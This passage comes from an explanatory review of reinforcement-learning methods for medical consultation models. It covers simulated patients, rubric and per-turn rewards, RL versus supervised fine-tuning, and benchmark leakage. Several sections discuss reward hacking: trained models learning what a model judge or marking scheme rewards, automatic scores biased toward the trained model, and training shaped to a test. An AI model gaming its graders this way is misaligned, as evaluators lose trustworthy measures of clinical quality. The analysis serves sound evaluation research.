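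Practising oncologists wrote the oncology cases, and other specialists supplied the correct next steps. The trained model did better on accuracy, completeness and usefulness, but not significantly better on safety and triage. Oncologists who read 100 of the cases blind judged that its questions were better targeted and it picked up red flags sooner. The paper summarises their impressions but gives no figures for how often they preferred each model.

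They also criticised the trained model for repeatedly asking several questions in one message, which could overwhelm someone who has just learned they may have cancer. It does the same with Wendi, asking in one message about her allergies and whether anyone in her family has had unexplained swelling. She mentions only her penicillin allergy. The model never asks about her family again, although it later lists a hereditary form of swelling among the possible diagnoses. The length penalty may encourage grouping questions this way, since it counts turns, not questions.

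AgentClinic's gains are promising but uncertain. If training had made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear about 18% of the time on the exam cases (p = 0.176) and 8% of the time on the hospital cases (p = 0.079). On the hospital cases, the trained model held longer conversations, with an average of 15.8 turns compared with 11.2.

Most of the trained model's improvement on CRAFT-MD seems to come from better use of the facts, or from a better way of stating the diagnosis. It gained 3.2 points over the base model even when it received the whole case in writing. Having to question the patient lowered the base model's score by 23.2 points and the trained model's by 21.7, a difference of only 1.5 points. Liévin and colleagues instead read the results as a sign that the model had learned to gather information better, because the largest gain came when it had to question the patient.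 They also say that none of the CRAFT-MD gains was statistically significant, which looks too strict for the free-text scores. The 95% confidence intervals for the questioning condition, 55.9 to 60.3 for the base model and 60.1 to 65.5 for the trained model, barely overlap, and intervals that overlap so little usually go with a significant difference.

### What clinicians preferred

To test the third level of transfer, clinicians designed new telehealth cases, and Google ran both models on them inside a harness that its engineers had tuned for the base model. The comparison was demanding because the harness already made up for many of the base model's weaknesses. Board-certified physicians then compared pairs of consultations without knowing which model had conducted each one.

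The physicians preferred the trained model's consultation in 87.6% of 97 pairs and the base model's in 10.3%. They preferred the trained model most often for how completely it gathered information (90.7%), followed by its management plan (75.3%) and its diagnosis (66.0%). They rated most pairs as tied on the safety of the plan, but preferred the trained model in 42.3% and the base model in 3.1%. They found no significant difference in how often the two models made things up.

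In one case, a woman demands abdominal surgery for a fistula, an abnormal passage between organs. The base model accepts this and lists a fistula or abscess among its diagnoses. The trained model asks what makes her think she has one, and she says she doesn't. It also asks twice whether she could be pregnant, a possibility the base model never raises, and the second time explains why doctors need to know before choosing scans and treatments.

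Another case is harder to judge. A 64-year-old man has twice had trouble speaking that morning, which suggests a temporary blockage of blood to the brain and a high risk of stroke. The base model asks one compound question about his symptoms and stops. Its note then lists high blood pressure and diabetes, which were in his case file but he had never mentioned. Over about ten turns with the trained model, he reports both conditions and his father's fatal stroke. The reviewing physician preferred the trained model's consultation but wondered whether such a patient should go straight to hospital. Reviewers read finished transcripts and don't have to sit through extra questions during an emergency, so their ratings may favour thoroughness more than patients would.

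### How far the gains generalise

Gemini models wrote the training cases, played the patients and graded the results. The base model is also Gemini, so any preference the judge has for its own family's style should affect the scores of both the base and trained models. A more serious concern is that the trained model may have learned what this judge rewards and which questions get this simulated patient to talk. The multi-visit and oncology tests used new cases and criteria but kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and the oncology test also kept the basic design of the training patient.

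Liévin and colleagues found direct evidence that the automatic marking was biased toward the trained model. On the telehealth cases, Gemini also scored each consultation from 1 to 5 against a rubric written for that case. Where the physicians preferred the trained model, its median lead was 0.61 points. In the 12 pairs where they didn't, it still led by 0.31. Liévin and colleagues attribute this to training against similar automatic scores. The lead was larger where physicians agreed, so the marks carry some information, but a lead of a few tenths of a point could be mostly bias. Several other automatic gains on the telehealth cases were smaller than that, including 0.18 for treatment and 0.07 for safety, although those used different scales.

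The physicians' ratings are good evidence that the model learned more than how to please the judge. They don't settle the question about the patients, because those 97 consultations also used simulated patients. AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD are more helpful on that question, since each has its own patient design and checks the diagnosis against a known answer, although the paper doesn't name the models that played the patients. On these tests, the gains were only about 3 to 7 points when the model had to name the diagnosis itself.

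The trained model is probably more thorough, and doctors probably notice. The evidence that it diagnoses better outside Google's own simulations is weaker, though most of the results are in its favor. The earlier AMIE study had people play the patients and judge the consultations, but none of these tests did both.

Liévin and colleagues say the results are evidence against "pure reward hacking", but this does not rule out some reward hacking. They acknowledge that several scores are close to their maximum and that the training run was short, so a longer run against the same judge might produce worse results. They also note that the model practised only text consultations with English-speaking US patients and never received the result of a test it had ordered. The patients, including those who tried to mislead it, were language models following instructions.

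### Other ways to reward a consultation

#### Scoring every turn

*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward after each message, which avoids spreading one score over twenty messages. Other copies of Qwen3-8B played the patient and the judge. The judge marks each of the doctor's messages from −5 to +5 on eight qualities, including safety, accuracy, information gathering and empathy. The reward is usually a weighted average of these marks, scaled to between −1 and 1, but a negative mark for safety sets it to −1, and a negative mark for reasoning or accuracy sets it to −0.75, however kind or complete the message is. This keeps many minor points from outweighing a dangerous omission, as they can in ordinary rubrics. At the end of the conversation, the model earns 1 point for the right diagnosis or 0.5 for a partly right one.

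Doctor-R1's score rose from 25.1 to 36.3 on 500 HealthBench conversations. Part of this gain came from looking up successful exchanges from its training and adding them to its prompt. Without this feature, it scored 31.7. Removing the safety rule lowered the average score only slightly but raised the share of unsafe replies from 0.8% to 1.8%, or from about four to nine of the 500.

MAQuE is a better test of Doctor-R1's questioning than HealthBench, which scores only one reply. MAQuE uses simulated patients who vary in how they speak, think and react. Doctor-R1's diagnostic accuracy on this benchmark rose from 49% to 60%. Training evidently changed the model's manner much more than its thoroughness. Its empathy score rose from 43.2 to 93.8, while its score for how much its questions covered rose only from 33.5 to 38.5.

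In the test furthest from training, two physicians rated 80 sampled dialogues and scored Doctor-R1 about as highly as GPT-5 and Baichuan-M2, a model four times its size. These comparisons with other models don't measure what the training added. The experiments on individual parts of the method also need some caution. Lai and colleagues print the same 13 scores for a version trained with a different RL algorithm and for one with a simpler way of retrieving past exchanges, so one set may be mislabelled.

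#### Scoring part of a consultation

The Chinese company Baichuan chose a middle course for its medical models, as Liévin and colleagues describe. Baichuan-M2 practises with simulated patients based on medical records, but its multi-turn training scores a segment of the conversation against a rubric that another model writes for that point. For Baichuan-M3, the company divided the consultation into questioning, possible diagnoses, tests and final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and the model must do well enough at one to reach the next. This makes credit easier to assign, but it rewards the model less for asking early questions whose value appears only in the treatment plan.

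Lai and colleagues evaluated Baichuan-M2 with their MAQuE test and physician ratings, both very different from its own training setup. The model reached 57% accuracy on MAQuE, slightly below Doctor-R1, but outscored Doctor-R1 on HealthBench Hard by 23.7 to 18.7. Neither result includes a score for M2's base model. Liévin and colleagues compare M3's design with their own, but don't compare performance.

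#### Scoring the information a question should bring

Verma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Medical Conversational AI through Online Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Rewards*, reward each question for how much it should reduce uncertainty about the patient. A program keeps a list of facts in the case that haven't come up yet. For each fact, it estimates the probability p that the question will bring it out, and the question earns:

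information gain = sum over the remaining facts of [1 − H(p)]

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 1 when p is 0.5. Suppose the only fact left to uncover is that Wendi takes lisinopril. Asking for the name of her pill might have a 95% chance of revealing it, for a reward of 0.71. Asking about the weather might have a 5% chance, but the reward is also 0.71, because the formula gives the same reward when a question is almost certain to fail as when it is almost certain to work. A question with an even chance earns nothing. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, the information reward doesn't distinguish useful questions from useless ones. The model's improvement may come more from the other part of the reward, in which GPT-4o-mini marks each question for relevance and other qualities.

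The team trained two small models on 350 short cases that doctors wrote for the health company Avey. It then compared the histories the models wrote with the originals using F1, which combines how many of the facts a history includes with how much of it is correct. For the model based on DeepSeek-R1, F1 rose from 0.368 to 0.408 on 48 new Avey cases and from 0.256 to 0.289 on 50 longer MIMIC-IV cases. The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved less on the Avey cases and about as much on the MIMIC-IV cases.

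The MIMIC-IV result shows that the gain carried over to cases from a different source, but GPT-4o-mini played the patients in training, supplied part of the reward and graded the test. The grading can also penalise good practice. In one published example, a history loses marks for recording that the patient has no fever or cough, because the original doesn't mention either. A model that asked Wendi about her breathing and recorded that it was normal could lose marks in the same way. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves each question separately and doesn't plan the whole conversation.

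#### Scoring what the patient learns

NoteAid-Chatbot explains hospital discharge notes to patients instead of diagnosing them, so its developers could base the reward on what the patient understood. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a small Llama model on synthetic conversations about 8,000 notes. They then trained it with RL on 2,000 more notes, with GPT-4o-mini as the patient. After each conversation, the simulated patient took a multiple-choice test on the note, and the result determined the reward. The model's messages became shorter and easier to read, although the developers hadn't asked for that. They suggest that unnecessary detail made the simulated patient do worse on the test.

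In the test least like training, students took the patient's place and had 15 minutes to learn about a real discharge note by chat. The four students taught by the chatbot scored 71.9% on average, compared with 65.0% for five taught by a non-expert and 75.0% for four taught by an expert. This is the only experiment among these systems in which people talked to the trained model instead of reading its conversations. But the groups were too small for Jang and colleagues to test the differences statistically, and no students used the pre-RL chatbot for comparison.

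## Whether reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation

The clinical evidence only partly supports the idea that gains from RL carry over to new conditions better than gains from SFT. Studies that use both methods usually change several other things at the same time. Many machine-learning researchers expect RL to carry over better, a view often shortened to "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". If this held for clinical dialogue, the wider gains might make up for the problems reward scores cause.

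### Where the claim comes from

In "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from the numbers on four cards. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use left and right instead. On the text version of this task, reinforcement learning (RL) raised accuracy under the new rule from about 81% to 92%, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered it to about 1%. The RL runs started from a model that had already been fine-tuned, because the original didn't follow the required format reliably.

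The usual explanation is that RL trains the model on its own outputs and so changes it less. Suppose at one point in Wendi's consultation, the base model asks for the name of her pill in its own words 30% of the time, asks in an expert's words 1% of the time, and otherwise moves on without asking. RL rewards both ways of asking. If it eliminates the failures to ask and keeps the ratio between the two wordings the same, the model will use its own words about 97% of the time. SFT on the expert's examples pushes the model towards the expert's words every time.

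Both models now ask the question, but the SFT model has moved further from the base model. The KL divergence, which the KL penalty is based on, is −ln 0.31 = 1.17 for the RL model and −ln 0.01 = 4.61 for the SFT model. The extra movement doesn't improve the question, and it may disrupt the model's other abilities.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the distance a model moved from its starting point during training predicted how much it forgot of its earlier skills. But models trained with SFT forgot even less than those trained with RL when the SFT examples kept them as close as possible to their starting point. The reduced forgetting seems to come from training on text that the model was already likely to write, which RL does automatically.

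Later work also weakens the original contrast. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) re-examined the card game and traced much of SFT's failure to the use of identical instructions in every example. Models trained on examples with varied instructions and written-out reasoning did much better under new conditions. Jin and colleagues found in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) that performance under changed rules peaked early in SFT and then declined. Subsequent RL mostly restored the lost ability and added little beyond it.

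### The same model trained both ways

Unlike most clinical studies, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies SFT and RL separately to the same starting models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The table shows the change in score from the starting model, averaged over three training runs. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. ResearchQA asks scholarly questions that need long answers, and a judge marks the answers against a rubric.

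| Test | Subject of the RL training | SFT, 4B | RL, 4B | SFT, 8B | RL, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medicine | +9.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +5.0 |
| MedQA | Medicine | −5.7 | −2.6 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | −5.1 | +3.6 | −12.0 | +6.9 |
| ResearchQA | Science | +11.4 | +11.1 | +11.5 | +9.9 |

SFT did better than rubric RL on HealthBench at both model sizes, and it raised appropriateness, which rubric RL lowered. Both methods reduced accuracy on MedQA, but RL reduced it less. This modestly supports the claim that RL preserves more of what a model already knows. For the 8B model, though, the difference was only one percentage point, or about 13 of the 1,273 questions.

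The GPQA result can't show whether medical RL carries over to science, though its gap of nearly 19 points at 8B looks like much stronger support for RL. The team trained a separate RL model for each subject, and the one tested on GPQA was trained on science questions. The single SFT model was trained on a mixture of medicine, writing, dialogue and science. GPQA-Diamond is also small, at 198 questions, and scores varied across the three 4B RL runs (46.8, 48.0 and 39.4).

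The effect of SFT depended more on the test's format than on its subject. The SFT model got worse at multiple-choice questions in both medicine and science, and better at long answers in both. Imitating long answers may have weakened its ability to settle on one option. RL can cause the same problem, as it did in ConRub-Med.

The two methods also differed in training material and amount of computation. SFT trained three times on 26,162 example answers, each the highest-scoring of six under the rubrics, so the rubrics had shaped the SFT data too. A medical RL run generated and scored about 154,000 answers. The learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) was ten times higher for SFT than for RL, which could account for some of SFT's forgetting. *KlinikeBench* and *OpenTumorBoard*, which ran RL after SFT, had the same tenfold difference.

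### What RL adds after SFT

#### Whole consultations

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage on whole consultations. Clinicians in Canada and China wrote the benchmark's 333 cases. The model questions a simulated patient, looks up records and orders tests through software commands, and records a diagnosis, all within 32 turns. To pass, it must diagnose the patient correctly, use every required tool, meet any conditions on its orders, and ask about every topic on the clinicians' list. A topic the patient brings up unprompted doesn't count. Claude Opus 5, the best of 31 models, diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly but passed only 29.4%.

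For the training experiment, Fang and colleagues used 283 cases for training and 50 for testing. In 42 of the test cases, the diagnosis appears nowhere in the training set, so remembering the training diagnoses would not help much. For SFT, 27 configurations of leading models attempted the training cases, and Qwen3-4B learned from 1,235 consultations that had passed in full. Two RL runs then continued from the SFT model. One rewarded only the diagnosis, and the other combined all four requirements:

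reward = (2 × diagnosis + tools + conditions + share of topics covered) / 5

Each of the first three terms is 1 if the model meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives the results on the 50 test cases.

| Qwen3-4B | Correct diagnosis | Topics covered | All required tools | Passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.0% | 39.7% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| SFT | 39.0% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 8.0% |
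| SFT, then RL on diagnosis | 44.0% | 76.8% | 32.0% | 10.0% |
| SFT, then RL on all four | 42.0% | 73.1% | 32.0% | 6.0% |

SFT improved every measure, and the 95% confidence interval for its gain in full passes runs from 2 to 15 points. The model learned a way of working that it could apply to unfamiliar diseases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT only memorises. Part of what it learned was probably how to operate the software, since the untrained model almost never used all the required tools. The training and test cases also came from the same project, so the gain is at the first level of transfer.

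RL's contribution is unclear. The rate of full passes was 2 points higher than with SFT alone when RL rewarded only the diagnosis (95% interval −7 to +12), and 2 points lower when it rewarded all four requirements (−11 to +7). These results come from step 30 of a planned 315, before the model had gone through all the training cases once, so they don't show what a full run would achieve.

The study did not train a model with RL alone. If only full passes were rewarded, such a model would probably have learned very little, because the untrained model never passed a test case and GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail. Rewarding correct diagnoses would have been more workable, since the untrained model already got the diagnosis right about a quarter of the time.

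A model can fully pass a test case despite communicating poorly. After SFT and RL, Qwen3-4B passed a case of ventricular tachycardia (a dangerous fast heart rhythm) even though it produced garbled statements and, when it ran out of turns, recorded a broad diagnosis with high confidence.

#### Discussions among specialists

*OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gain from RL on tumour boards, meetings at which cancer specialists discuss and agree on a patient's care. The benchmark contains 611 cases from recorded meetings on YouTube, with 184 cases from 66 meetings reserved for testing. The model receives a case summary and slides, then writes the whole discussion and a final plan. A judge model rates from 1 to 5 how closely the plan matches the real board's.

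The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can read images, on 366 recorded discussions and then applied reinforcement learning. In the table, unusable outputs are those with no conclusion to judge, and they automatically score 1. The column that excludes these outputs is calculated from the published averages. The last column averages separate ratings for drug or radiation treatment, surgery, next steps and clinical trials.

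| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Match with the board's plan | Unusable outputs | Match without unusable outputs | Four decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.58 | 22 | 1.66 | 1.78 |
| SFT | 1.67 | 3 | 1.68 | 2.11 |
| SFT, then RL | 1.86 | 4 | 1.88 | 2.23 |

On the main scale, most of SFT's gain came from producing usable answers more often, while RL still added about 0.2 points when unusable outputs were excluded. The order is reversed on the four decisions, where SFT added 0.33 points and RL only 0.12.

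RL also had an advantage in how the test was marked. Its reward used the test's instructions for rating the match with the board's plan, word for word, and the same scale for the four decisions, while SFT used only the recorded discussions. The model may therefore have learned through RL to satisfy this marking scheme as well as to plan better. RL also started from the model after 10 of the 50 passes of SFT. If the published SFT score comes from a later pass, the difference between the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

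Both gains are small in clinical terms. On the main scale, a score of 2 already means the plan would lead to meaningfully different care from the board's, and the final model averaged below 2.

### The reward can matter more than the method

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, ran RL with and without SFT first, although on exam questions instead of dialogue. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MedQA. In the SFT stage, the model learned to imitate reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written for about 5,000 of the questions. One version of RL rewarded the correct option and a basic format. The other also rewarded a structured argument whose conclusion referred back to the reasoning.

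On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions kept out of training, the untrained model scored 46.8%.

| Reward | RL alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option and basic format | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Correct option and structured argument | 55.1% | 58.1% |

Starting with SFT lowered the score by one point under the simpler reward and raised it by three under the richer one. Switching from the simpler reward to the richer one added five to nine points. SFT had a bigger effect on how the model reasoned. Under the simpler reward, model judges counted 1.88 self-corrections per answer with SFT and 0.40 without it. Every trained version also made more unsupported claims than the untrained model, so longer or more careful-looking reasoning was not always more reliable.

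*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same thing about rewards. At each of four model sizes, the team compared Qwen3 without further training with three trained versions: one after SFT alone, one after SFT followed by RL that rewarded only the right option, and one after SFT followed by RL with a new reward. They call the last method ClinMPO. Its reward comes from a model trained on questions generated from 4,474 psychiatry articles. That model scores the reasoning on five clinical points, such as the choice of treatment, and on its clarity and organisation.

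The training set contained the 7,112 questions that at least 9 of 13 language models had answered correctly. The other 1,737 formed the test set, so the trained models had to apply what they learned to harder questions. ClinMPO scored highest at every model size. It raised the 4B model's accuracy from 24.8% to 30.4% and the 8B model's from 28.3% to 32.4%. Medical students scored 30.9%.

The ordinary RL model is more relevant to the general claim, and it did no better than SFT. Across the main diagnostic categories, ClinMPO's 4B model led SFT by 2.4 points and ordinary RL by 3.0, which puts ordinary RL about half a point behind the SFT model it started from. When Lin and colleagues grouped the questions by clinical skill instead, ordinary RL and SFT were level. The 8B results are similar. RL seems to have helped here only when the reward was based on more than the answer key.

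Outside psychiatry, the study compared only ClinMPO with the untrained models. ClinMPO scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons on other medical questions, but often by very little. On the Chinese benchmark CMB, the 8B model answered two more of 2,844 questions correctly. These results suggest that the psychiatric training did little harm elsewhere, but they can't show that RL transferred better than SFT because the SFT models weren't included in the comparison.

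ClinMPO also fits poorly with the idea that RL leaves a model closer to where it started. The questions it got right were almost uncorrelated with those its base model got right (−0.03 to 0.03), even though training included a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. For SFT, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.39. Guessing may explain some of the low correlation with ClinMPO, since the untrained 4B model was about as accurate as random choice among four options.

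### Tasks where imitation is enough

Savage, Ma and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method related to RL. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. The pairs in this study were fixed in advance, so the model didn't learn from its own attempts as it would in RL.

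The team trained two older models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, first with SFT and then with DPO. Each cell below shows the scores before training, after SFT, and after DPO. F1 again combines completeness with correctness.

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary infection (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Answer open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
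| Summarise a hospital stay (1 to 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Send a message to a doctor or an assistant (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52 or 0.58, 0.66 |
| Decide whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

(The paper gives two figures for Mistral's SFT score on sending messages to the right person.)

To identify urinary infections, the model had to apply a simple rule that required both white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. SFT on 300 examples was enough for this, and left almost nothing for DPO to improve. DPO helped more with exam questions and with sending messages to the right person, where the criteria are harder to put into a rule, but it didn't help Mistral judge urgency.

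Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations while DPO produces a deeper grasp of the task, but their experiments don't test this. DPO's rejected answers add no information here, because a message can go only to a doctor or an assistant, so the right choice already reveals the wrong one. DPO may have done better because it makes better use of the same examples, or because the model received a further round of training. The second explanation is less likely because the team had set the length of each training run by looking for the point where errors stopped falling.

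The summaries are weaker evidence for DPO, because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred examples and graded the results. All the test cases also resembled the training cases, so the study shows which method learned each task better but doesn't test which transferred better. DPO took two to four times as much computing time, which is hard to justify for a task that SFT had already almost solved.

### Which tasks favour which method

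SFT is the better first choice when the model needs to learn a clear rule or a procedure it rarely carries out on its own. *KlinikeBench* supports this for tool use and history-taking, and the urinary infection task supports it for rules. The conclusion is fairly firm for small models with good examples to copy. The examples in *KlinikeBench* came from much stronger models and had all passed a demanding test, whereas PreA got worse when it copied ordinary consultations. A developer whose model is already among the strongest has fewer better ones to imitate.

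RL or preference training is more promising when the model can already produce both good and bad answers and a reliable score can distinguish them, as in diagnosis, treatment planning and less clear-cut triage. But the evidence for this is weaker. RL's effect in *KlinikeBench* could be zero, its gain in *OpenTumorBoard* was measured partly with the marking scheme used in training, and ordinary RL added nothing to SFT in the psychiatric study. For questioning a patient over many turns, RL has another advantage because it trains the model on the results of its own questions. ResidencyRL's gains are consistent with this, although that study had no SFT version for comparison.

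*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* favours SFT on well-chosen examples over ordinary rubric RL for single written answers to health questions. RL lowered MedQA scores less than SFT did, which is a reason to consider it when a model also has to keep its exam knowledge, but this result comes from one pair of related models and one set of SFT examples.

None of these studies shows that RL in general transfers better than SFT in clinical dialogue. A direct test would train one base model by SFT, by RL, and by both, using the same cases and similar amounts of computation. Clinicians would then compare the consultations blind on another group's patients. The SFT data would also need to include the model's own successful consultations. Note2Chat's model improved when it trained on such examples after ordinary SFT, so imitation may provide some of the benefit that researchers attribute to RL.

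## Leakage, repeated use and small samples in held-out tests

A score on held-out cases measures what a model learned only if no information about those cases reached the model or its developers beforehand. *Leakage*, also called contamination, is any route by which such information reaches them. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how it can happen during pretraining, fine-tuning and after a model's release.

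### How much a leak adds to a score

Suppose a model already knows a share c of the test items and answers all of them correctly, and gets a share a of the other items right. Then:

score = c + (1 − c)a

With a true accuracy of 60% and 10% of the items leaked, the score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 64%.

The effect on a measured gain depends on when the leak happened. If the 10% came from pretraining data, the base model knows those items too. A real improvement from 60% to 70% then shows up as a rise from 64% to 73%, so the leak hides a little of the gain. If the items got in during the clinical training, only the trained model knows them, and training that taught it nothing else still appears to add 4 points. A comparison with the base model therefore protects against old leaks much better than against new ones. (It isn't perfect protection, since clinical training might help a model recall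 questions it had half memorised.)

The formula also assumes that a model answers every leaked item correctly, which is usually too pessimistic. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three copies of six complete benchmarks, mixed with 10,000 other examples. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples. The gain of nearly 11 points is large, but the formula would have predicted a score of 100%.

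### Published questions in pretraining data

MedQA and similar question sets have been online for years, so most large models have probably been trained on some of the questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) looked for signs of this in twelve current models. They showed each model only the answer options for 2,576 exam questions and asked it to write each missing question. A judge model decided whether each attempt matched the original.

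The best models rebuilt about a quarter of the questions. On average, the twelve models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% of the rest. If memory explained the whole difference, it would add about 0.25 × 7.4 = 1.9 points to the overall score of a model that rebuilt a quarter of the questions. Without the answer options, the difference grew to 14.5 points, which would add about 3.6 points to that score. Some of the difference must come from difficulty, because easy questions are easier both to rebuild and to answer. But a model may also have seen questions that it can't rebuild, so these estimates could be too low.

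Another result from the study suggests that the models had not simply memorised the answer keys. All twelve models missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions in the full study, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same unofficial answer. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. A model that had memorised the keys would have repeated their mistakes. This evidence is limited, though, because the 107 exclude every question for which even one model gave the official answer.

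Other checks test whether models have memorized the exact wording of test items. *MedFact* (2025) gave models the first half of each of its Chinese medical texts and compared their continuations with the real second half. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) asked models to pick out the original exam question from several paraphrases. Both found negligible contamination.

A clean result on such a check makes leakage less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model can show little sign of having been trained on the test questions. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned directly on medical question sets could reproduce only 14% to 21% of the answer options that researchers had removed.

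### HealthBench as training material

HealthBench's conversations come with physicians' rubrics, so some researchers use them for training as well as testing. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a random 4,000 of the 5,000 conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses 2,000 for training, 500 for validation and 2,500 for testing. Fan and Yoon trained on conversations outside HealthBench Hard and tested on those in it.

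All three divisions keep the test conversations out of training, but the two sides still share a source and a style of marking. In HealthBench Consensus, which *RubricsTree* (2026) uses for both training and evaluation, they share the criteria themselves. The same few criteria recur throughout, so dividing the conversations can't separate them. (*RubricsTree* does use its own rubrics for the training reward.)

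A clean split can also cause leakage later. If a model is trained on a random 4,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, its training data will include about 800 of the 1,000 in HealthBench Hard. Another group that reports the model's score on HealthBench Hard will be testing mostly on training data, perhaps without knowing it.

#### Synthetic data modelled on the test

A test can shape the training data even when none of its conversations are included. A tutorial from OpenAI (2025) on reinforcement fine-tuning starts from GPT-4.1's results on HealthBench Hard, where the model met the criterion of seeking more context to reduce uncertainty in only 9 of 53 conversations. The tutorial uses GPT-5 to write 20 new messages in the style of three of those conversations, including one from a user who wants a definite cause for a clicking knee. The new messages are about minor matters such as sleep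 or a new gym routine. Twelve are used for training, four for validation and four for testing.

The reward is then based on the HealthBench criterion, and the grader's instructions can include the three original conversations as marked examples. The skill the model practises, the style of the messages and the standard for a high mark therefore all come from the test, but a search for copied text would not flag any of the 12 training messages.

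The tutorial is a demonstration, and OpenAI openly describes the data as inspired by HealthBench. Asking for missing information is a useful skill. But if a developer trained a model on similar data at a larger scale and then reported a higher HealthBench Hard score, the score would partly reflect practice for that test. It would be fairer to measure whether the model also asked better questions on a benchmark that was not used to design the training.

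### Choosing a model by its test score

Leakage can also occur when developers use test scores to choose a model. Suppose they save ten versions of a model during training, known as checkpoints, test each on the same 200 cases, and report the highest score. If every checkpoint has a true accuracy of 60%, each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. If the ten scores were independent, the highest would average about 65%, which is 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy.

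Real checkpoints get many of the same test cases right and wrong, which brings their scores closer together. With a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, the best checkpoint would still score nearly 64% on average. The score is inflated as much as in the example where 10% of the test leaked, even though no model has trained on any test cases.

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on a separate validation set and run the test once. The 500 validation conversations in *Rubrics as Privileged Information* make this possible. For ORBIT, the medical model trained with rubrics imitating HealthBench's, Wang and colleagues used HealthBench Hard both for their main result and to compare judges, rubric writers and ways of filtering the training data. The comparisons mostly used a different judge from the main result, but the same conversations.

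Choosing among versions can't plausibly explain ORBIT's gain of about 20 points, but it does make small differences between versions hard to interpret. For example, the model scored 20.2 with no filtering and 19.7 or 19.9 with moderate filtering, and their order might well have been different on another 1,000 conversations.

Different research groups also reuse the same tests. ORBIT, ClinAlign, Health-SCORE, MetaRubric and KMed-31B all report scores on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 conversations. Researchers are more likely to notice and copy methods that happen to score well on it, so the field's methods gradually adapt to those conversations.

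### What duplicate filters miss

The usual way to find copied test items is to search the training data for overlapping text, such as 13 matching words in a row or a matching string of 50 characters. This catches copies but few rewordings. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) makes the general point that removing the original questions can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data that lead to the same answers.

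In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. On two programming benchmarks, no standard contamination filter removed more than 6.5% of these matches.

They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of only half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. On TrueDetective, a related test of solving mysteries, it stayed at about 28%. The model had apparently learned how MuSR problems work without getting better at mysteries in general. The TrueDetective result is weak evidence for this, because the model scored close to chance both before and after fine-tuning. Training on reworded logic puzzles, by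 contrast, produced almost no gain on other puzzles from the same set.

ResidencyRL's filter is stricter than a search for copied strings. It breaks each patient summary into three-character sequences, gives rare sequences more weight, and scores the similarity of two summaries from 0 to 1. Liévin and colleagues removed near-copies, with a similarity above 0.9, from the training pool and replaced any test case that scored above 0.45 against a training case or another test case.

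But a filter like this compares wording, so it can miss that two cases have the same solution. Suppose Marcus, 58, has a swollen tongue a week after he starts ramipril. His age, symptoms and drug differ from Wendi's, and his summary could share little text with hers. But both drugs are ACE inhibitors, and asking "Which blood pressure pill do you take?" solves both cases.

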